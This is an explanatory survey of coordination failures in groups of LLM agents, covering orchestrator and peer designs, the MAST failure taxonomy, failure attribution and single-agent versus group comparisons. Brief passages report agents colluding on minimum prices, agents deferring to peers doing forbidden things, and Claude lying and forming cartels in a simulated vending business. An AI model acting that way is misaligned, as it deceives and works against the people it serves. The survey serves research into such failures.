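# Coordination failures in groups of LLM agents: dividing work, sharing memory and deciding together

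## Groups of LLM agents and what counts as a coordination failure

A large language model (LLM) is a neural network that learns from large amounts of text to predict the next fragment of a text. On its own, it answers a prompt and stops. An agent is a language model that software runs in a loop, with instructions, tools and a record of what it has done so far. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026), in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for the Australian government, divide the loop into three steps: the model plans how to make progress, acts through its tools, and observes the outcome before it plans again. An agent that repairs software, for example, reads the failing test, edits a file, runs the test again and continues from the result. A fixed script that calls a language model cannot change course in this way. Reid and colleagues note that words such as "plan" and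 "decide" describe the model's output and do not imply a human-like mind.

A multi-agent system consists of two or more agents that exchange messages or act on the same files, tools or environment. Often all the agents run on the same model, but the content of their context windows differs. A context window is the text a model can take into account at one time, measured in tokens, or word fragments. It holds the agent's instructions, the messages so far and the results of each tool call. Two agents running on the same model share its training, but neither has a record of what the other did unless that information is added to its own window. The window can also overflow. *How we built our multi-agent research system* (2025), by Anthropic, the company that develops the Claude models, describes a research assistant whose lead agent saves its plan to a separate store at the outset, because the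 software cuts off anything beyond 200,000 tokens.

### Why people use several agents

Several agents can search in parallel. When Anthropic asked for all the board members of the information technology companies in the S&P 500, a lead agent divided the companies among subagents and found the answers. A single agent, searching one company after another, failed. On Anthropic's own internal research test, Claude Opus 4 leading Claude Sonnet 4 subagents outperformed Opus 4 alone by 90.2%, but the two sides did not have the same budget.

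A second agent can also keep irrelevant text out of the first agent's context window, where answers tend to get worse as such text accumulates. Anthropic's *When to use multi-agent systems (and when not to)* describes a customer-service agent that has to look up an order while diagnosing a technical fault. The lookup adds more than 2,000 tokens of order history. A separate agent can read the history and return only the 50 to 100 tokens that the diagnosis needs. The drawback is that the agent writing the summary must judge what the diagnosis needs without having seen the fault.

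Specialised roles help when a single agent would have so many tools, often 20 or more, that it would start to pick the wrong ones. Another reason to use several agents is cross-checking, where one agent drafts a reply to a customer and another compares it with the product documentation. The check is only as good as its criteria. According to Anthropic's *Multi-agent coordination patterns* (2026), a checker told only to see whether the draft is good will approve almost anything.

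In Anthropic's data from 2025, a single agent used about four times as many tokens as a chat, and a multi-agent system about 15 times as many. In January 2026, the company estimated that a group uses 3 to 10 times as many tokens as one agent on an equivalent task, because agents duplicate context, send each other messages and summarise results for every handoff (the passing of work or information from one agent to the next). Some teams spent months on elaborate multi-agent designs and then found that a better prompt for a single agent worked equally well. Anthropic's advice to start with one agent deserves some weight because the company earns more when customers use more tokens.

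### Common arrangements

In the most common starting design, an orchestrator splits the task among subagents and combines what they return. In code review, a typical use, one subagent looks for security flaws, another checks the tests, a third examines style, and the orchestrator writes a single review. The result depends heavily on how well the orchestrator delegates. Early versions of Anthropic's research assistant gave subagents short instructions such as "research the semiconductor shortage". One subagent then investigated the car-chip crisis of 2021 while two others duplicated each other's work on 2025 supply chains. Information also flows poorly between subagents. If the security subagent finds a flaw that affects another subagent's analysis, only the orchestrator can pass it on, and critical details are often lost after several handoffs.

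A pipeline puts roles in a fixed order. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2025) outlines one for a factory's supply chain, in which the first agent forecasts demand, the second orders materials, the third schedules production and the fourth arranges shipping.

Peer agents have no leader and usually coordinate through a shared memory, meaning any store that several agents read and write, such as a file, a forum or a code repository. For example, four agents might study one research question, with one reading academic papers, another industry reports, a third patents and a fourth the news. Each posts findings that the others can use immediately. But no agent is responsible for stopping two of them from following the same lead, or from replying to each other in a loop that uses up tokens without converging.

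In a debate, several agents consider the same question, read one another's answers and revise their own, and then a vote or a judge decides the outcome. In one experiment in Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026), groups of four agents discussed two options, such as two job candidates, and then voted.

Simulated societies are used more in research than in production. Researchers give each agent its own role and interests, such as those of a fisher who shares a lake with several others, and observe how the group behaves over many rounds. Working systems often combine designs, such as an orchestrator for the whole task and a shared store for one part of it.

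Long before LLMs, researchers in distributed artificial intelligence studied how separate programs could solve a problem jointly, starting in the 1970s. Smith's contract net protocol of 1980 allocated work by auction. A manager program announced a task, other programs submitted bids, and the manager awarded the contract. Hearsay-II, a speech-understanding system from Carnegie Mellon University, used a "blackboard", a common data store where specialist programs for sounds, words and syntax posted hypotheses and built on each other's entries. The designers of these systems fixed the message formats in advance. In 2023 several research groups built systems in which language models acted as the agents and wrote to each other in ordinary prose. CAMEL paired a model acting as user with a model acting as assistant, ChatDev and MetaGPT cast models as the staff of a software firm, and Generative Agents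 populated a small simulated town with them. Free text made such groups far easier to build, but it removed the fixed formats that a program could use to check messages.

### Miscoordination, conflict and collusion

A coordination failure is a bad group result caused by how the agents' actions, information or decisions combine, even though each agent could do its own part.

Reid and colleagues' invented supply chain shows why the last condition matters. The forecasting agent misreads a bar chart, taking 10,500 units for 105,000, and the purchasing agent trusts the forecast and places rush orders for ten times the material needed. The misreading is an individual mistake, and a single agent running the whole chain could have made it with the same result. But if the purchasing agent had last year's orders on file, the group would have held evidence against the forecast, and failing to compare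 the two figures would be a coordination failure. Reid and colleagues expect LLM agents to accept a peer's output uncritically in most such situations.

Agents may also fail together because their goals differ, or do harm because they cooperate too well. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) separates these cases by whether the agents have the same goals and whether people want them to cooperate.

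| Failure | Goals of the agents | Do people want cooperation? | Example from Anthropic's experiments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Miscoordination | The same | Yes | Coding agents propose clashing changes to one program and abandon them |
| Conflict | Different, at least in part | Yes | Three agents have orders to rewrite one program in three different languages |
| Collusion | The same or different | No | Competing sellers agree on a minimum price |

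In the first row, agents have the same goal only if they win or lose together, as members of a relay team do, so two runners who want the same medal don't qualify. Hammond and colleagues demonstrated miscoordination with two copies of GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI model. They trained one on the American rule that drivers move right for an emergency vehicle, and the other on a convention, which they attribute to India, of moving left. A vision model described each traffic scene to both copies. The pair failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 simulations (77.5%), compared with 2 of 40 (5%) for copies without the special training. Each driver followed its own rule correctly. The researchers had planted the incompatible rules and the drivers had no chance to agree on one, so the experiment shows that competent agents can fail in this way, but not how often they do.

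In the same scheme, conflict is any outcome among agents with partly different goals in which at least one agent could have done better without any other doing worse. The agents need not be openly hostile. In GovSim, a 2024 benchmark that Hammond and colleagues discuss, 15 language models managed shared resources such as a fishing lake, and even the most advanced kept the resource from collapse in only 54% of cases. Conflict can also arise among agents with a single owner, such as when a company gives its finance agent and its personnel agent separate targets but a shared budget.

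Collusion has no universally accepted definition. In law and economics, it usually means secretive cooperation at the expense of others. Hammond and colleagues widen the term to cover unwanted cooperation between AI systems, partly because intent is hard to ascribe to simple trading algorithms. Here, collusion means cooperation among agents against the interests or instructions of the people they work for.

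The scheme sorts failures by what the agents are trying to achieve, with plain incompetence treated separately. That separation is hard to maintain with LLM agents, because an agent that leaves the decisive fact out of its message has the same goal as the other agents but is bad at one part of pursuing it. This still counts as a coordination failure if the agent could have done the work with all the facts. A finer classification of what goes wrong inside a group is based on about 1,600 recorded runs rather than on the agents' goals.

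The distinctions matter because a remedy for one failure can worsen another, and because the failures may change differently as models improve. Anderson, in *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, reports OpenAI's view that training agents to serve under an orchestrator played an important role in making them defer to other agents. Such deference helps against miscoordination but is dangerous when the other agents are doing something forbidden. Conversely, when Anthropic trained Claude to resist hostile agents, Claude began to lie and form cartels in a simulated vending business. Hammond and colleagues think it reasonable to expect that miscoordination will ease as models get better at communicating and predicting one another, while conflict and collusion may get worse as models become more capable.

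### Comparing the group with one agent

To find out whether a bad result comes from coordination, researchers can give the whole task to one agent. The solo baseline is the score of a single agent that has all the information and, where possible, the same token budget as the group. The loss from working as a group is then

loss = solo score − group score.

A group of agents may fail because the problem is too hard for the model, so the group needs to be compared with a single agent that has all the same facts. If the single agent also fails, the division of the facts explains little. If it succeeds almost every time and the group does not, each agent could have reached the answer with all the facts, and the failure came from how they worked together.

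Comparing a group with a single agent at equal token budgets matters mainly when the group wins, because a group that loses despite a larger budget needs no correction for it. Anthropic found that token use alone explained 80% of the variance in performance on BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure information on the web. Part of the 90.2% advantage of its group of research agents may therefore come from using more tokens, which a single agent could also have done. Only a comparison at equal token budgets can separate that effect from the benefit of using a group.

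The test can't be used in every case. The material may exceed one context window, which is often the reason for using a group. When agents have contradictory orders, there is no single task to give one agent. In a real incident, nobody ran the comparison. The evidence then has to come from the trace, the full record of messages and actions in a run, and, where possible, from changing one condition at a time. Agents also act differently from run to run under identical instructions, so comparing one failed run with one successful run proves little.

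### How small errors add up

Anthropic's engineers warn that errors compound in long-running agents, and a short calculation gives the scale. If each step of a task succeeds with probability *p* and every step has to succeed, the whole chain of *n* steps succeeds with probability *p*ⁿ. With *p* = 0.95:

- five steps: 0.95⁵ ≈ 0.77, or 77%
- ten steps: 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.60, or 60%.

The same arithmetic applies to one agent that takes all ten steps, so it is not by itself an argument against groups. A group adds handoffs between agents. If ten agents take one step each and each of the nine handoffs preserves the necessary information 98% of the time, the chance of success falls from 60% to about 50% (0.95¹⁰ × 0.98⁹). The 98% is an illustrative assumption.

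The formula assumes that errors are independent and that nobody checks the work. If a reviewer catches and repairs half of the errors at each step, *p* rises to 0.975 and ten steps succeed about 78% of the time. Errors that tend to occur together do less harm in a chain than the formula suggests, because they are concentrated in fewer runs and leave more runs clean. However, they make cross-checking less effective. If three agents are each right 95% of the time and err independently, their majority is correct in 99.3% of cases, but if they always make the same mistakes, it is correct in only 95%, the same as a single agent.

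## What 1,600 recorded runs of seven agent frameworks show

A framework is a software package that sets up agents, assigns their roles and controls which agent writes to which. In *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025) studied recorded runs of seven open-source frameworks on programming, mathematics and general assistance tasks. They counted every run that missed its goal as a failure, whatever the cause, so their data cover more than coordination failures.

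### How the taxonomy was built

The researchers built the Multi-Agent System Failure Taxonomy (MAST), which has 14 failure modes in three categories, without starting from a list of expected failures. They read more than 150 traces from five of the frameworks, described each problem in their own words, and grouped the descriptions into types until further traces produced nothing new. The traces averaged over 15,000 lines, and each annotator spent more than 20 hours reading them.

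Such a list is useful only if different readers apply it in the same way. Three annotators therefore labelled the same traces independently, and the team measured their agreement with Cohen's kappa:

κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ)

Here *p*ₒ is the observed rate of agreement and *p*ₑ is the rate that chance alone would produce. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. The correction matters for rare failures. If two annotators each mark a failure mode at random in 10% of traces, they agree on 82% of them (0.9² + 0.1²). An observed agreement of 90% would then give a kappa of only 0.44.

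In the first round, on five traces, kappa was 0.24. The annotators then rewrote, split and merged the definitions, and eventually reached 0.88. That is high, but it comes from 15 traces, and people who hadn't helped work out the definitions might agree less.

Cemri and colleagues labeled the remaining traces using a judge, a language model instructed to apply the definitions. The judge, OpenAI's o1, agreed with the experts at a kappa of 0.77. In a further check on two frameworks not used to build the taxonomy, agreement was 0.79. Using the judge, the team could extend the dataset to more than 1,600 traces, so most of the labels come from a model rather than a person.

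| Category | Failure mode | What happens | Share of labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| System design (44.2%) | Disobeying the task specification | An agent ignores a stated requirement | 11.8% |
| | Disobeying the role specification | An agent acts outside its role | 1.5% |
| | Step repetition | An agent repeats finished work | 15.7% |
| | Loss of conversation history | An agent loses track of earlier messages | 2.8% |
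| | Unawareness of termination conditions | An agent does not recognise when to stop | 12.4% |
| Inter-agent misalignment (32.3%) | Conversation reset | A conversation starts again without reason | 2.2% |
| | Failure to ask for clarification | An agent proceeds on an unclear instruction | 6.8% |
| | Task derailment | The work drifts away from the task | 7.4% |
| | Information withholding | An agent does not pass on a relevant fact | 0.8% |
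| | Ignoring another agent's input | An agent disregards what it receives | 1.9% |
| | Reasoning–action mismatch | An agent's action contradicts its own reasoning | 13.2% |
| Task verification (23.5%) | Premature termination | Work stops before the task is complete | 6.2% |
| | No or incomplete verification | Nobody checks the result properly | 8.2% |
| | Incorrect verification | A check approves a wrong result | 9.1% |

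One run can receive several labels, and the percentages are shares of all labels, so they are not the proportion of runs with each problem. In an earlier version of the study, with about 200 traces, the three categories had shares of 41.8%, 36.9% and 21.3%. Their order stayed the same as the dataset grew, but their shares changed by several percentage points.

The category name "inter-agent misalignment" can be misleading, because its largest part, reasoning–action mismatch, can also occur in an agent working alone. A lone agent can also repeat steps or stop too early. Only two modes need a second agent by definition, withholding information and ignoring another agent's input, and together they make up 2.7% of the labels. The true share of coordination failures is probably higher, since unasked questions and false approvals often arise between agents, but working out how much higher would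 require a solo baseline on the same tasks.

### Roles in a simulated software company

ChatDev, one of the seven frameworks, simulates a software company. Each agent has a role prompt, a standing instruction that describes its job, and developers of much larger coding swarms use such prompts too. The work passes through a fixed series of conversations between two agents, in which one gives instructions and the other responds:

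1. The chief executive and the chief product officer settle what kind of product the user wants.
2. The chief executive and the chief technology officer choose a programming language.
3. The technology officer instructs the programmer, who writes the code.
4. A reviewer reads the code and the programmer revises it.
5. A tester runs the program and reports errors to the programmer.
6. The agents write a manual.

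Later pairs receive the request and the results so far, but not the earlier discussions. MetaGPT, another simulated software company, works more like an assembly line. Its product manager, architect and engineers pass on documents in set formats, such as a list of requirements or an interface design, and have less room for open conversation. In both systems, specialisation should let each agent concentrate on a smaller problem and give at least one agent the job of catching the others' mistakes.

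A chess program that ChatDev produced shows how both benefits can fail to appear. The user asked for a two-player terminal game that accepts moves in standard chess notation, such as "Qd4". The coding phase instead produced a program that expected the coordinates of the starting and target squares. A single agent could also have failed to follow the specification in this way. The reviewing agent then checked whether the code would compile, but did not play a game, compare the input format with the request or test the moves against the rules of chess. ChatDev delivered the program as finished.

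The group had both the request and the program, and comparing them required no special skill. The false approval therefore looks more like a coordination failure than the original mistake does. The designers had created a reviewer, but its role did not include checking the program against the request.

A clearer request does not always help. When Cemri and colleagues asked ChatDev for a standard version of Wordle, a game with a new five-letter word every day, it wrote a game that drew its words from a short fixed list. They repeated the request and explicitly told ChatDev not to use a fixed list, but the new version had one again, along with new errors.

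### Failure rates and the effect of redesign

Six of the frameworks failed in 41% to 86.7% of runs with GPT-4o and Claude 3 models.

| Framework | Test | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| AG2 | OlympiadBench, competition mathematics | 41.0% |
| MetaGPT | ProgramDev, small programs | 60.0% |
| Magentic-One | GAIA, questions for a general assistant | 62.0% |
| ChatDev | ProgramDev, small programs | 66.7% |
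| HyperAgent | SWE-Bench Lite, software repairs | 74.7% |
| AppWorld | Test-C, tasks across several apps | 86.7% |

These rates cannot be used to rank the frameworks, because the tests differ in difficulty. Only ChatDev and MetaGPT attempted the same set of tasks, and their rates differ by 6.7 points, or about two programs out of around 30. The rates also do not show that groups do worse than single agents, because they include no single-agent results for comparison.

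Cemri and colleagues conjecture that better models will not remove the failures in MAST. They compare agent groups with human organisations, which can fail badly even with capable members if their structure is flawed. To test the effect of structure, they kept the model fixed and changed the design of two systems.

In ChatDev, the product officer sometimes took over the chief executive's role and ended discussions early. The researchers rewrote the role prompts so that only the senior agent in a conversation could close it, and told the checking agents to consider unusual cases. Success on a set of small programs rose from 25.0% to 34.4%. Separately, they changed the topology (which agents pass work to which) so that code went back for revision until the technology officer confirmed that the programmer had dealt with every review comment, or until it reached the maximum number of rounds.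 This raised success to 40.6%. The three scores fit 8, 11 and 13 successes in 32 programs, so even the larger gain is five programs. On HumanEval, a set of short coding problems where ChatDev already scored 89.6%, the prompt change brought the score to 90.3% and the topology change brought it to 91.5%.

The other system was a mathematics solver built with AG2. With GPT-4, a better prompt that included a verification step raised accuracy from 84.75% to 89.75%, while splitting the work among a problem solver, a coder and a verifier raised it only to 85.5%. With GPT-4o, each change raised accuracy from 84.25% to about 89%. The new roles helped GPT-4o far more than GPT-4, which somewhat weakens a claim that design matters more than the model.

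These experiments show that design can matter when the model stays the same. They don't show that design matters more than the model's ability, which would require changing both and comparing the effects. ChatDev's revision loop also used more model calls, so extra computation may account for part of its gain. Most of the small programs still failed after either change, and the scores don't show whether the better design was not good enough or the model was too weak.

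A workable design can fail because the model is too weak. In *MASLab* (2025), a common test bed for multi-agent methods, researchers examined the failures of AgentVerse, a framework that begins by recruiting a team of agents, with the small model Qwen-2.5-14B. Format errors, where the model did not write its output in the form the software required, made up 57.4% of its errors on MATH, a mathematics test, and 52.9% on MMLU-Pro, a test of general knowledge. The researchers chose this case because it was an outlier, so the percentages are not typical, but a stronger model could have avoided many of these errors without any change to the team.

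MAST is also hard to use as a guide to design because, as *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) points out, a developer cannot tell from a system's architecture which of the 14 failure modes it is likely to show. The taxonomy describes failures after they happen, but to support the claim that design causes them, it would need to predict which designs produce which failures.

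### Measurements with newer models

The rates in the two tables date from the period of GPT-4, Claude 3, Qwen2.5 and CodeLlama, and are best read as history. Single agents have become more dependable since then. In *Claw-Eval* (2026), a test of individual agents, the share of tasks solved in all three attempts rose by 2.7 to 8.7 percentage points from each model to its successor. But the best model, Claude Opus 4.8, still failed a quarter of the general tasks at least once in three attempts. A group built from such agents still starts with some individual errors, though fewer than ChatDev did.

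*Training LLMs for Multi-Agent Collaboration with Verifiable Information Rewards* (2026) provides a closer re-measurement, using MAST's definitions and judge instructions with a newer judge, GPT-5-mini. It examines conversations among small models (Qwen3 with 4 and 8 billion parameters and Gemma 3 with 4 billion) before and after training the models to use shared information better.

| Category | Conversations affected before training | After training |
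|---|---|---|
| System design | 88.2% | 88.3% |
| Coordination between agents | 67.8% | 62.0% |
| Verification or termination | 58.8% | 53.5% |

These percentages are shares of conversations and can total more than 100%, so they do not show a rise from MAST's 44.2%, 32.3% and 23.5%. Training changed the models but not how the agents were arranged, and coordination and verification failures both fell by more than five points between the columns. Model ability therefore has some effect on these failures, contrary to the strongest version of the design thesis. System-design failures did not fall, which fits Cemri and colleagues' view. These results come from small models, and larger ones may behave differently.

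*Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026) applies MAST to agents running on newer models such as Gemini 3 Flash. However, the overall share it reports for each failure mode matches the one Cemri and colleagues reported, so these shares cannot count as an independent measurement. Other researchers have moved to narrower taxonomies, such as the one in *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026), which covers failures of deliberation.

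### Which agent, and at which step

A developer who wants to repair a system needs to know more than the type of failure. Failure attribution means finding the agent and the step responsible for a failed run. Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, define the target with a hypothetical correction. For agent *i* acting at step *t*,

Δ(*i*, *t*) = 1 if the run failed but would have succeeded with that action corrected, and 0 otherwise.

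An action with Δ = 1 is a decisive error. If a run contains several, the earliest counts as the cause.

The last rule is a convention that affects which agent gets the blame. In the supply chain from Reid and colleagues, the decisive error is attributed under this rule to the forecasting agent that misread the chart, not the purchasing agent that could have caught the mistake. Counts of decisive errors therefore probably understate failures of checking and coordination.

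To see whether models could do this work, Zhang and colleagues built the Who&When dataset from the failures of 127 multi-agent systems. Three experts labeled each of 184 failures with the agent and step at fault and an explanation. This took them 84 hours in total, or nearly half an hour per failure. Sometimes they had to open the websites an agent had visited to check whether the information it missed was there at all. The experts were unsure about 15% to 30% of their first labels and settled those cases by discussion.

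The researchers tried three ways of having a model investigate a failure. The model read the whole log at once, went through it one step at a time until it found a mistake, or repeatedly chose the half it judged to contain the mistake. The best accuracy was 53.5% for identifying the agent at fault and 14.2% for identifying the step. On logs from Magentic-One, a more mature system that experts had designed by hand, the best accuracy for the step was 8.77%. Reasoning models such as o1 were not accurate enough to be useful either.

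Finding the agent at fault is easier than finding the step, partly because there are fewer possibilities. Magentic-One has five agents, so picking one at random is right a fifth of the time, while a log may have a hundred steps. *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (2026) adds that an investigator can choose the wrong step and still name the right agent, because the same agent usually speaks many times. The step is hardest to find in long logs. *DCFA* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that earlier methods found the right step in about 15% of logs with 10 steps, but in almost none with close to 100.

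A failure often becomes visible at a later step than the one where it began. One agent may invent a missing figure, a second may use it in a calculation and a third may report the result. An investigator who looks for suspicious statements may pick any of the three. Newer methods therefore reconstruct how information moved through the run. *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (Liao, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) traces the final wrong answer back through its inputs and separately searches for loops in which agents keep trying the same thing without progress. This leaves at most four candidates, and the method then uses a model to judge which correction would have made the run succeed.

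On Who&When, this method's accuracy in finding the right step was 3.45 percentage points above the previous best for hand-built systems and 4.40 points above it for automatically generated ones. Wang and colleagues, who also trace dependencies between steps, report an improvement of up to 8.27% over earlier methods. *ASCon* (2026) reports much higher scores, 81.58% for finding the agent and 63.90% for finding the step, but its main test is different, so these scores do not measure progress on Who&When.

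Better methods still depend on judgements about what would have happened if a mistake had been corrected. The experts behind Who&When did not re-run the systems with each mistake corrected, and neither does the method of Liao and colleagues. DoVer, which *Dittany* (2026) describes briefly, intervenes at a suspected step and runs the system again. This gives stronger evidence, although one successful repeat may be luck.

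Developers also can't rely on error messages to detect failures. In *MAESTRO* (2026), a test suite for multi-agent systems, 75.17% of failures produced a plausible but unusable answer and no error message. When the researchers gave several judge models the same answers and definitions of failure, the models' classifications differed on the more specific causes.

### Whether agents track what others know

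One possible cause of misalignment is that one agent misjudges what another knows or needs. Psychologists call the ability to represent another's knowledge and intentions theory of mind. In *ToMAS*, Ishfaq and Melo (2026) went through MAST's traces to see how many misalignment failures they could turn into test questions about theory of mind. A trace qualified if one agent had identifiable knowledge or needs, a second agent acted without taking them into account, there was enough evidence to identify a better action, and the failure could be turned into a question with a reasonably clear answer.

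In one such case, a supervising agent worked with account passwords, but the agent in charge of Spotify needed an access token. In another, from MetaGPT, the coding agent wrote a time as hours and minutes in a field that accepts only an hour from 0 to 23. The testing agent then tested the schedule without checking that field.

Of the 242 misalignment traces the pair examined, 39 (16%) met all the conditions, 146 did not, 21 were ambiguous, and 36 had no suitable peer whose knowledge an agent could have misjudged. The pair had already excluded 258 mathematics traces from AG2 because the assistant's partner there only executed code, as it did in all eight of the traces they checked closely. Many failures labelled inter-agent misalignment therefore do not involve two agents in any meaningful sense.

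The 16% is not an estimate of how often agents misjudge one another, because a trace may record too little to show what an agent knew, and 217 of the 242 traces came from MetaGPT. Within MetaGPT, 28 of 53 traces with GPT-4o qualified, compared with 4 of 47 with Claude and none of 86 with CodeLlama. The tasks and types of failure also varied, so these counts do not show which model understands its partners better.

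All 13 ChatDev traces in the sample were ambiguous, often because of a setting in the framework. In one, the user wanted a command-line program and the programming agent built a graphical interface, but ChatDev's configuration specified a graphical design, so it is unclear whether the agent ignored the user or followed the framework.

Ishfaq and Melo also used the 39 questions to train a small model, Qwen2.5-1.5B. The training steps were so small that the model hardly changed, and it passed the same 2 of 28 test questions as the untrained version. So the experiment gives no evidence on whether practice with real failures teaches agents to keep track of what the others know.

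## A team against a single agent at the same cost

Cemri and colleagues' failure rates lack a single-agent comparison. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) provides one. The researchers, from Google and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, tested one agent and four kinds of group on six benchmarks, using nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. A 2026 revision covers 260 combinations of model, benchmark and arrangement.

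### One agent and four kinds of group

The groups differed in which agents could write to each other:

- Three independent agents worked separately, and the software joined their outputs without comparing them or taking a vote.
- An orchestrator divided the task among three subagents and checked their results over as many as five rounds.
- Three peer agents debated for three rounds and settled on a common answer.
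- A hybrid group had an orchestrator, but its subagents could also send each other some messages.

All arrangements had the same prompts, tools and budget of reasoning tokens, which averaged 4,800 per trial. The members of a group had to share the budget that a single agent had to itself. Orchestrated groups succeeded almost as often as the single agent on average (46.3% against 46.6%), but the single agent had about three times as many successes per 1,000 tokens. The groups must therefore have used about three times as many tokens in total, despite the equal reasoning budget.

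| Benchmark | Task | One agent: success rate | Orchestrator and subagents: relative change | Independent agents: relative change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finance Agent | Financial analysis | 34.9% | +80.8% | +57% |
| BrowseComp-Plus | Finding information across websites | 31.8% | +0.2% | −35% |
| Workbench | Office tasks such as e-mail and calendars | 62.9% | −1.2% | −11% |
| SWE-bench Verified | Software repairs | 52.2% | −3.1% | −14.9% |
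| Terminal-Bench | Command-line tasks | 34.4% | −19.2% | +1.7% |
| PlanCraft | Crafting items in Minecraft | 56.8% | −50.3% | −70.0% |

On Finance Agent, the team scored 63.1% and the single agent 34.9%, a relative gain of 80.8%. A question about a merger can be split into regulatory news, company filings and effects on operations, which subagents can research in parallel. The single agent researched them one at a time and covered each less thoroughly.

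PlanCraft tasks are sequential. To make a diorite wall, an agent looks up the recipe, moves six blocks onto the crafting grid and crafts the wall. The orchestrated group assigned the recipe to one agent, the inventory to another and the crafting to a third. But looking up the recipe takes one step, and every agent could already see the inventory. Only the third agent did necessary work, and messages between the agents used up tokens that the group needed for reasoning.

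Peer agents did best on web research (+9.2%) and office tasks (+5.6%). The average change across all groups and benchmarks was −0.3%, so the type of task mattered far more than simply having other agents.

Kim and colleagues propose a rule of thumb that adding agents helps little or does harm once a single agent solves about 45% of the tasks. On the software and command-line benchmarks, the rule held for 15 of 16 model-benchmark pairs, although each pair was tested on only 20 tasks. Workbench is an exception, because a single agent solved 62.9% of the tasks there and peer agents still did better.

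The statistical support for the rule is weaker than the paper's conclusion suggests. The rule depends on an interaction between the single agent's score and the number of agents. That interaction has a p-value of 0.004 if all 260 results are treated as independent, but 0.105 after correcting for the fact that they come from only six benchmarks. After the correction, the data still support a different claim, that groups tend to do well on tasks where a single agent does well.

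The nine models date from 2025 or earlier. In a further test on BrowseComp-Plus, GPT-5.2 scored 45% as a single agent and 48% in its best group. Gemini 3.0 Pro scored 36% and 50%, and Gemini 3.0 Flash scored 34% and 48%. Groups thus kept their advantage on this task with better models, though it was small for GPT-5.2. The researchers' equation predicted that the hybrid group would do best with each of the three models, but a different type of group did each time.

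### What error amplification measures

Kim and colleagues use the term "error amplification" for two quantities. One compares the failure rates of the group and the single agent:

amplification = (1 − group success rate) / (1 − single-agent success rate)

A ratio above 1 means the group fails more often than the single agent. The ratio is 0.830 / 0.432 ≈ 1.9 for independent agents on PlanCraft and 0.369 / 0.651 ≈ 0.57 for the orchestrated group on Finance Agent. The researchers give a typical range of 1.1 to 1.3. When calculated from the average success rates across all six benchmarks, the ratio is 1.18 for independent agents and close to 1 for the other three groups.

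The paper's better-known figures are much larger: 17.2 for independent agents, 7.8 for peer agents, 5.1 for hybrid groups and 4.4 for orchestrated groups. These are estimates, based on the tokens in the traces, of how much extra work coordination failures cause, with a single agent set at 1.0. They do not mean that independent agents gave 17 times as many wrong answers, which would be impossible because the single agent already failed in more than half of its attempts.

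The researchers' explanation is that an orchestrator reads its subagents' reports before combining them and can catch mistakes, while nobody checks the work of independent agents. Some of their other data fit this explanation. Single agents failed to use a fact established earlier in 15.8% to 25.2% of cases, and orchestrated groups in 8.3%.

The figure of 17.2 is hard to interpret. Independent agents exchange no messages, and the researchers record no coordination failures for them, so it is unclear which failures caused the extra work. Amplification also did not help predict performance once the researchers controlled for other measures, such as efficiency (p = 0.658). The ranking of the groups is more informative than the size of the numbers, and the lowest-ranked design lacks even a majority vote.

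### The argument that splitting loses information

Tran and Kiela (2026), in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, give a theoretical reason to expect one agent to do at least as well as a group:

1. A single agent has the full context *C*, which includes the question, the material and its reasoning so far.
2. In a group, the agent that gives the final answer sees only messages *M*. The other agents wrote them from *C* and had no other source.
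3. Rewriting *C* as messages can't add information about the correct answer *Y*. In symbols, *I*(*Y*; *M*) ≤ *I*(*Y*; *C*), where *I* is mutual information, the amount by which knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. This is the data processing inequality.
4. An agent with *C* could write the same messages to itself and then decide exactly as the group does. Its lowest achievable error rate is therefore no higher than the group's.

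A group loses nothing if a summary keeps everything that matters, but the agent writing it has to know what matters. *PACE* (Sajjadi Mohammadabadi, 2026) gives a mathematical example, adapted here to light switches. Suppose the task is to say whether an odd number of three switches are on, and each agent sees one switch. The state of a single switch gives no information about the answer, so an agent that reports only what looks informative would report nothing, and the group could only guess.

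The argument is valid, but its premises often don't hold in real systems. Step 2 fails when subagents search different websites, because their messages then contain facts that the lead agent never had. *On the Reliability Limits of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Planning* (2026) distinguishes this access to new sources from further computation on existing information. Step 2 also fails if the deciding agent keeps the full context alongside the messages. The agent then loses no information, but Sajjadi Mohammadabadi proves that messages among agents with identical material don't add any either.

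Step 4 concerns the best possible use of the context, which real models don't achieve. The inequality compares messages with the full context, not with what an agent manages to use. For example, a model may multiply two ten-digit numbers wrongly even though the numbers fully determine their product. More computation can help even when it adds no information, and using a group is one way to add computation. Tran and Kiela expect groups to catch up when the context is so long or noisy that a single agent misses relevant parts.

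This reply may weaken as models improve. Anthropic's *Building multi-agent systems* points out that compaction, in which an agent condenses its own history, already lets single agents work for much longer. But compaction can lose facts, so a single agent on a long task can still have the problem.

Splitting work can also save time. *Why future AI agents will be trained to work together* (2025), by the research institute Epoch AI, cites Anthropic's figure that parallel tool calls cut research time by up to 90% on complex queries. However, Anthropic reports that groups often take longer overall than a single agent. Both can be true because parallel work is faster than the same work done in sequence, but a group usually does more work than a single agent.

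### The token cost of communication

Agents in a group spend part of their budget on communication. In one Anthropic experiment with a planner, an implementer, a tester and a reviewer, the subagents spent more tokens on coordination than on the work itself. Anthropic therefore recommends dividing work by the context it needs. For example, the agent that writes a feature should also test it, because another agent would first have to learn how the feature works.

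The cost of a discussion grows faster than the number of participants. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi works out how many separate answers from one agent would cost the same as a discussion:

*k* = *KT* + (*T* − 1)*K*(*K* − 1)*r*

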